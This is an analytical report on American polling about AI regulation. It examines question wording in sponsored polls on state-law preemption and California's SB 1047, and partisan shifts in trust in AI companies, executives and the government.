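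The institute later ran a larger survey with a different company, which Michael Toscano, a co-author of the June write-up, reported with Stone in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). They acknowledged the institute's campaign against preemption but wrote that they had worded the new questions as neutrally as possible, and that several respondents had even complained of a bias towards the AI industry. Such complaints are weak evidence of neutrality, because they come from people angry enough to write a comment. The results are more persuasive, because some conflict with the institute's earlier claims. Although 62% of voters said states should be free to regulate AI at work and at home, Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who backed preemption. Republicans in strongly Republican states disliked such candidates, while those in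 Democratic states favoured them.

Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, commissioned a poll from Echelon Insights in May 2025. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 59% of voters, including 50% of Republicans, opposed putting a ten-year block on state AI rules into the budget bill. When told in another question that the block could roll back protections for children online, 70% of voters, including 68% of Republicans, said Congress should not do it.

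Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group then leading a coalition against preemption, told Democrats that "Donald Trump and some Republicans" were behind a preemption bill before asking whether Democratic leaders should support it. Only 15% said yes, but the question mixes opinions of the bill with opinions of Trump. In the same week, the industry group TechNet reported the opposite headline result. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 75% of registered voters wanted "a single national AI development policy", a phrase that doesn't mention what the states would lose.

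### California's SB 1047

The clearest YouGov example of a sponsor's wording is a poll on SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for catastrophic risks and add safeguards where needed. Economic Security Project Action, which co-sponsored the bill, had YouGov poll 1,136 registered voters nationwide on September 11–13.

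The question about California's SB 1047 in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) described the bill at length, with a failing power grid and biological weapons as examples of what it might prevent. It called the required safeguards "reasonable" and gave no argument against them. Among respondents, 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were unsure. A follow-up question with no unsure option asked whether Governor Newsom should sign or reject the bill, and 80% chose sign and 20% chose reject. Without that option, support was two points higher and opposition was eight points higher, but the sponsor's headline, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), gave only the 80%.

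AIPI, which also wanted stricter rules, had polled on the bill that summer using arguments from both sides, including the concern that it would harm small and open-source developers most. In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it. Republicans supported it by 44% to 33%. AIPI's poll was about two months older and focused on California, so wording may not explain all of the 19-point gap in support between the two polls.

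Critics still objected to the way supporters of the bill had polled on it, so AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with an economist who opposed the bill. More than six in ten California voters still favoured it, and supporters outnumbered opponents by two and a half to one, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. This poll is the best answer any of the sponsors has given to the charge of leading questions, because an opponent helped write the questions. It also suggests that the 80% figure overstated support for the bill, but that a majority did favour it.

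Bold Decision (2024) asked 1,005 likely California voters that August where policy on safe AI would be best made, and 51% chose the federal level while 25% chose the states. Its memo presented this as a reason to doubt SB 1047. But voters can prefer a federal law and still want a state one while Congress has not passed one, as half of AIPI's national sample did two years later.

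## Do Americans trust AI companies, or the government, to manage the risks?

Most Americans have little confidence in AI companies or the government to manage the risks. In March 2024, YouGov found that 28% were confident that companies would develop AI responsibly and 26% that the government could regulate it effectively. Overall confidence in the government was about as low in 2026, but by then Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans.

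Pollsters also ask about trust in AI itself, which is different from trust in AI companies or the government to manage its risks. Someone can rely on a chatbot for recipes and travel plans while thinking the company that makes it is reckless.

### Trust in AI as a tool

In December 2025 YouGov asked 1,287 adults how far they trusted AI to provide information or make recommendations. Only 5% trusted it a lot and 26% somewhat, while 41% distrusted it and 23% were neutral. In an Economist poll two months later, YouGov (2026) found that 35% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount, 58% trusted it not much or not at all, and only 7% gave any other answer. Many people who would have picked the neutral option in December probably had to take a side in February, so the 17-point difference in distrust doesn't show a rise of that size.

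Trust also depends on the task. In a separate December survey, 18% trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 53% did not. In spring 2026, YouGov found that 47% trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but 23% trusted it that much to make ethical decisions. Better models could raise these figures without changing how much people trust AI companies or the government.

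### Companies and the government side by side

In its March 2024 survey, YouGov asked "How much confidence do you have in the following?" about two items: "That technology companies developing AI will do so responsibly" and "The ability of the U.S. government to effectively regulate AI".

| Confidence | Companies | Government |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 3% | 7% |
| A fair amount | 25% | 19% |
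| Not much | 31% | 35% |
| None at all | 30% | 30% |
| Not sure | 11% | 9% |

The two-point difference between the totals is too small to show that Americans trusted one more than the other. The totals are also hard to compare because the question on companies is about how they will behave, while the question on the government is about what it is able to do. A person might think that companies are able to be careful but unwilling, and that the government wants to regulate AI but doesn't know how.

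At least 46% of respondents had confidence in neither AI companies nor the government, because the shares with confidence in each add up to only 54%. The true figure is probably higher, because the groups with the most confidence in companies also had the most in the government. The next table shows the share of each group with a great deal or a fair amount of confidence.

| Group | Companies | Government |
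|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 34% | 32% |
| Independents | 20% | 19% |
| Republicans | 30% | 25% |
| Under 30 | 45% | 40% |
| 30 to 44 | 36% | 34% |
| 45 to 64 | 20% | 18% |
| 65 and over | 15% | 15% |

The differences between Democrats and Republicans here could be due to chance. A clearer difference is that 37% of Republicans had no confidence at all in the government, compared with 21% of Democrats. Independents had the least confidence in both AI companies and the government, partly because about one in six were unsure.

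Confidence in the government varied much more by age than by party, with a 30-point gap between the youngest and oldest respondents. Only 125 respondents were under 30, so that group's margin of error is roughly 12 points, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance. False answers from panel members posing as young people may have widened it. Among those under 30, 17% claimed a great deal of confidence, compared with 2% of people 65 and over. But people aged 30 to 44 were also more than twice as likely to be confident as the oldest group, so the pattern doesn't depend only on the youngest respondents.

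Pew Research Center, which recruits respondents at random, got nearly the same overall results as YouGov. Its *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in 2024, 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. YouGov's equivalent figures were 65% and 61%, so its opt-in panel is unlikely to explain the low confidence.

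### The companies and their leaders since 2024

Pew's overall figure for companies was still 59% in February 2026. A month later, CBS News (2026) reported that Americans had little confidence in AI companies to ensure the technology is used appropriately, based on a YouGov poll of 2,500 adults.

The next CBS poll, in May, asked whether AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI for each of four purposes. It found that 78% said yes to giving themselves more power, 78% to replacing human workers, 71% to scientific and medical advances, and 68% to making tasks easier. At least 49% must have said yes to both power and scientific advances, so many people believe the companies are both seeking power and doing useful work. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that information access and scientific research were the most positive associations people had with AI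 companies.

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, found much higher trust in companies. In its survey of 2,036 people in August and September 2025, 50% trusted tech companies to provide "effective and appropriate AI governance", while 35% trusted the federal government (Fathom, 2025). Trust in companies probably didn't rise 22 points after YouGov's 2024 survey, since Pew found no overall change between 2024 and 2026. Respondents may also have taken "tech companies" to include the makers of their phones, whereas YouGov specified companies developing AI. Still, people trusted companies at least as much as the government in all three organisations' surveys.

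YouGov has also ranked AI brands, but by preference rather than trust. Among adults who had used generative AI in the past 30 days, YouGov (2026) found that 33.7% liked or preferred using ChatGPT most, 18.2% Google's Gemini and 6.1% Anthropic's Claude. These figures exclude people who avoid AI because they distrust its makers.

The Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores companies' reputations, comes closer to measuring trust. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. The Harris Poll (2026) notes that tech companies had better reputations among Democrats in the previous decade, and ties the reversal to worries about job losses, the environment and concentrated wealth. The Washington Times (2026) links it to an administration that favours AI and deregulation.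 Either could explain why Democrats turned against the companies, because the scores don't measure people's reasons.

YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), a daily question from November 13, 2026, was about the people who run AI companies rather than the companies themselves. A respondent might consider a chief executive honest and still expect competition to make the company careless. A rating of trustworthiness "in general" is also weak evidence of whether respondents think these leaders should make the rules. The 2023 poll covered that subject, and 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate AI.

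Young adults rated executives poorly in a CNBC survey in summer 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). The survey asked more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 35% trusting him. Of those surveyed, 69% said they did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI, and 81% did not trust Alex Karp of Palantir.

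In YouGov's 2024 survey, by contrast, 45% of people under 30 had confidence in the companies. The two results don't measure the same thing, since several of these executives are famous for reasons besides AI, and people can dislike an executive without expecting his company to be careless. But young people have probably become warier. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes towards AI had become less favourable that year, especially among young adults, who had also grown more sceptical of how businesses use it.

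### Does confidence in the government follow the White House?

In the May 2026 CBS poll, 6% of respondents said US government policy would certainly ensure appropriate use of AI, 26% said it probably would, 47% said it probably would not and 20% said it certainly would not. Among Democrats, 80% said it probably or certainly would not, compared with 76% of independents and 47% of Republicans. The age pattern had nearly disappeared, with 39% of people under 30 and 36% of those 65 and over expecting the policy to work, and somewhat lower shares in between.

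The 2026 question was about what policy will do and had no "not sure" option, so it can be compared only roughly with the 2024 question, after leaving out people who were unsure in 2024. Measured this way, confidence in the government changed little overall, from 29% in 2024 to 32% in 2026, because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. It fell from 34% to 20% among Democrats and rose from 27% to 52% among Republicans. Among independents, it went from 23% to 24%.

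Pew's results are better evidence of change because Pew asked about the same things both times. The figures are the share of respondents with little or no confidence, and Pew groups independents with the party they lean towards.

| Little or no confidence in | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| Government, 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies, 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
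| Companies, 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Under President Biden, Republicans were 16 points more doubtful than Democrats about the government's ability to regulate AI. Under President Trump they were 13 points less doubtful, a swing of 29 points. We would expect this if people judged the government by whether their own party was in charge. But Pew found that most people in the president's own party were still doubtful, including 54% of Democrats under Biden and 61% of Republicans under Trump. The wording of the CBS poll may therefore partly explain why 52% of its Republican respondents expressed confidence.

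Party loyalty towards the president doesn't explain the whole swing, because opinion of the companies moved the same way, by 13 points, and they did not change hands in January 2025. Some of the Democrats' new doubt may come from a worsening view of AI or the industry, or from a belief that the industry is now allied with Trump. But the swing in opinion of the government was about 16 points larger. This comparison is crude, but it suggests that trust in the government also depends on who runs it.

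People's ratings of Trump on AI depend heavily on what they think of him overall. YouGov's *Trump Issue Handling* (2026), a January survey of 2,226 adult citizens, put each of 52 issues to about half of them. On AI, 26% approved of his handling, 42% disapproved and 31% had no opinion. Only cryptocurrency had a larger share with no opinion. Among those with an opinion, 38% approved of Trump on AI and 40% approved of his overall job performance. Many respondents may have applied their view of the president to a subject they hadn't followed.

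By autumn, Trump's approval on AI may have been lower than his overall approval. YouGov asked the public the question again on September 15, this time as a daily question, in *Do you approve or disapprove of the way Donald Trump is handling* (2026). *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, began the same day. It lists no sponsor or polling company, so its results deserve some caution. In that poll, only 19% approved of his handling of AI policy and 52% disapproved, while 37% approved of him as president. Among Republicans, 77% approved of him overall, but 40% approved of him on AI and 42% were unsure. Most Republicans (73%) put safety ahead of innovation, but only 28% thought Trump did.

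*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, also found majority disapproval in early October. Only slightly more respondents trusted Democrats than Republicans on AI, and many trusted neither party or were unsure. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, 26% approved and 56% disapproved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Approval was the same as in YouGov's January survey, but disapproval was 14 points higher, which is consistent with people moving mostly from having no opinion to disapproving. Registered voters are also more likely than adult citizens overall to have political opinions, which would explain some of the difference.

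### Wanting rules but doubting the regulator

In spring 2026, 75% of adult citizens wanted more regulation of AI. A few weeks later, 67% of adults doubted that government policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately. If both figures applied to the same group of people, at least 42% of them would hold both views.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 65% said the government has done too little about AI. Someone who thinks this can consistently want more regulation and predict that policy won't keep AI in check. But this explains only doubts about the government's willingness to act. In polls by YouGov in 2024 and Pew in 2026, about two-thirds also doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively.

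Many Americans may see a mediocre regulator as better than none, even though they have no more confidence in the government than in AI companies. When Gallup asked who should test the safety of AI systems before release, 48% chose the government and 37% chose the companies. Only 16% would let each company write its own rules.

Many people may also have a different regulator in mind. In the same Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to do the testing, far more than chose the government. YouGov asks whether AI should be more regulated without naming a regulator, so someone who wants outside experts in charge can answer "much more" without trusting Congress or the White House. However, majorities have backed a federal agency whenever pollsters proposed one, although respondents may picture it as a body of experts at some distance from politicians.

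Dislike of the current administration is a weaker explanation. It would account for Democrats, 83% of whom wanted more regulation and 80% of whom doubted the government. But Republicans were much less likely to doubt the government (47%) and almost as likely to want more regulation (77%), so confidence in the regulator seems to have little to do with whether people want regulation. If we again combine the spring and May polls, at least 24% of Republicans must have wanted more regulation while doubting the government.

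Support for more AI regulation and a lack of confidence in anyone to manage AI may both express the same general unease about powerful institutions. In YouGov's spring survey, 74% were concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies, and 75% about it increasing the power of surveillance states. Someone with both worries could easily say that AI needs more regulation and that they have no confidence in anyone, without having thought about what a regulator would do. Such support might fade if a proposal raised prices or delayed new medicines.

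To separate these explanations, YouGov would need to put both questions to the same people, and ask about the government's willingness to regulate AI separately from its ability. It could also randomly assign respondents to be asked about regulation "by the federal government", about regulation "by independent experts", or with the usual wording. A large drop in support when the question named the government would show that many people had been thinking of a different regulator. If people who doubted the government's ability still chose its rules over the companies' own, they would be picking the option they considered less bad. Mentioning a realistic drawback of regulation to some respondents would show how much of the support is weakly held.

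Open-ended interviews could also help because they let people give their reasons. In YouGov interviews about what Americans want AI companies to know, participants wanted AI to be safe, transparent and "firmly under human control". But an AI conducted the interviews, with people who had agreed to chat with it, so the sample probably left out many of the Americans who trust AI least.

Pew's two surveys don't show how much of the swing is party loyalty alone, because both the president and policy changed between them. Democrats may have lost confidence because of what the new administration did, such as revoking Biden's order on AI. A better test would interview the same people just before and just after the White House next changes party, before the new president has done anything about AI.
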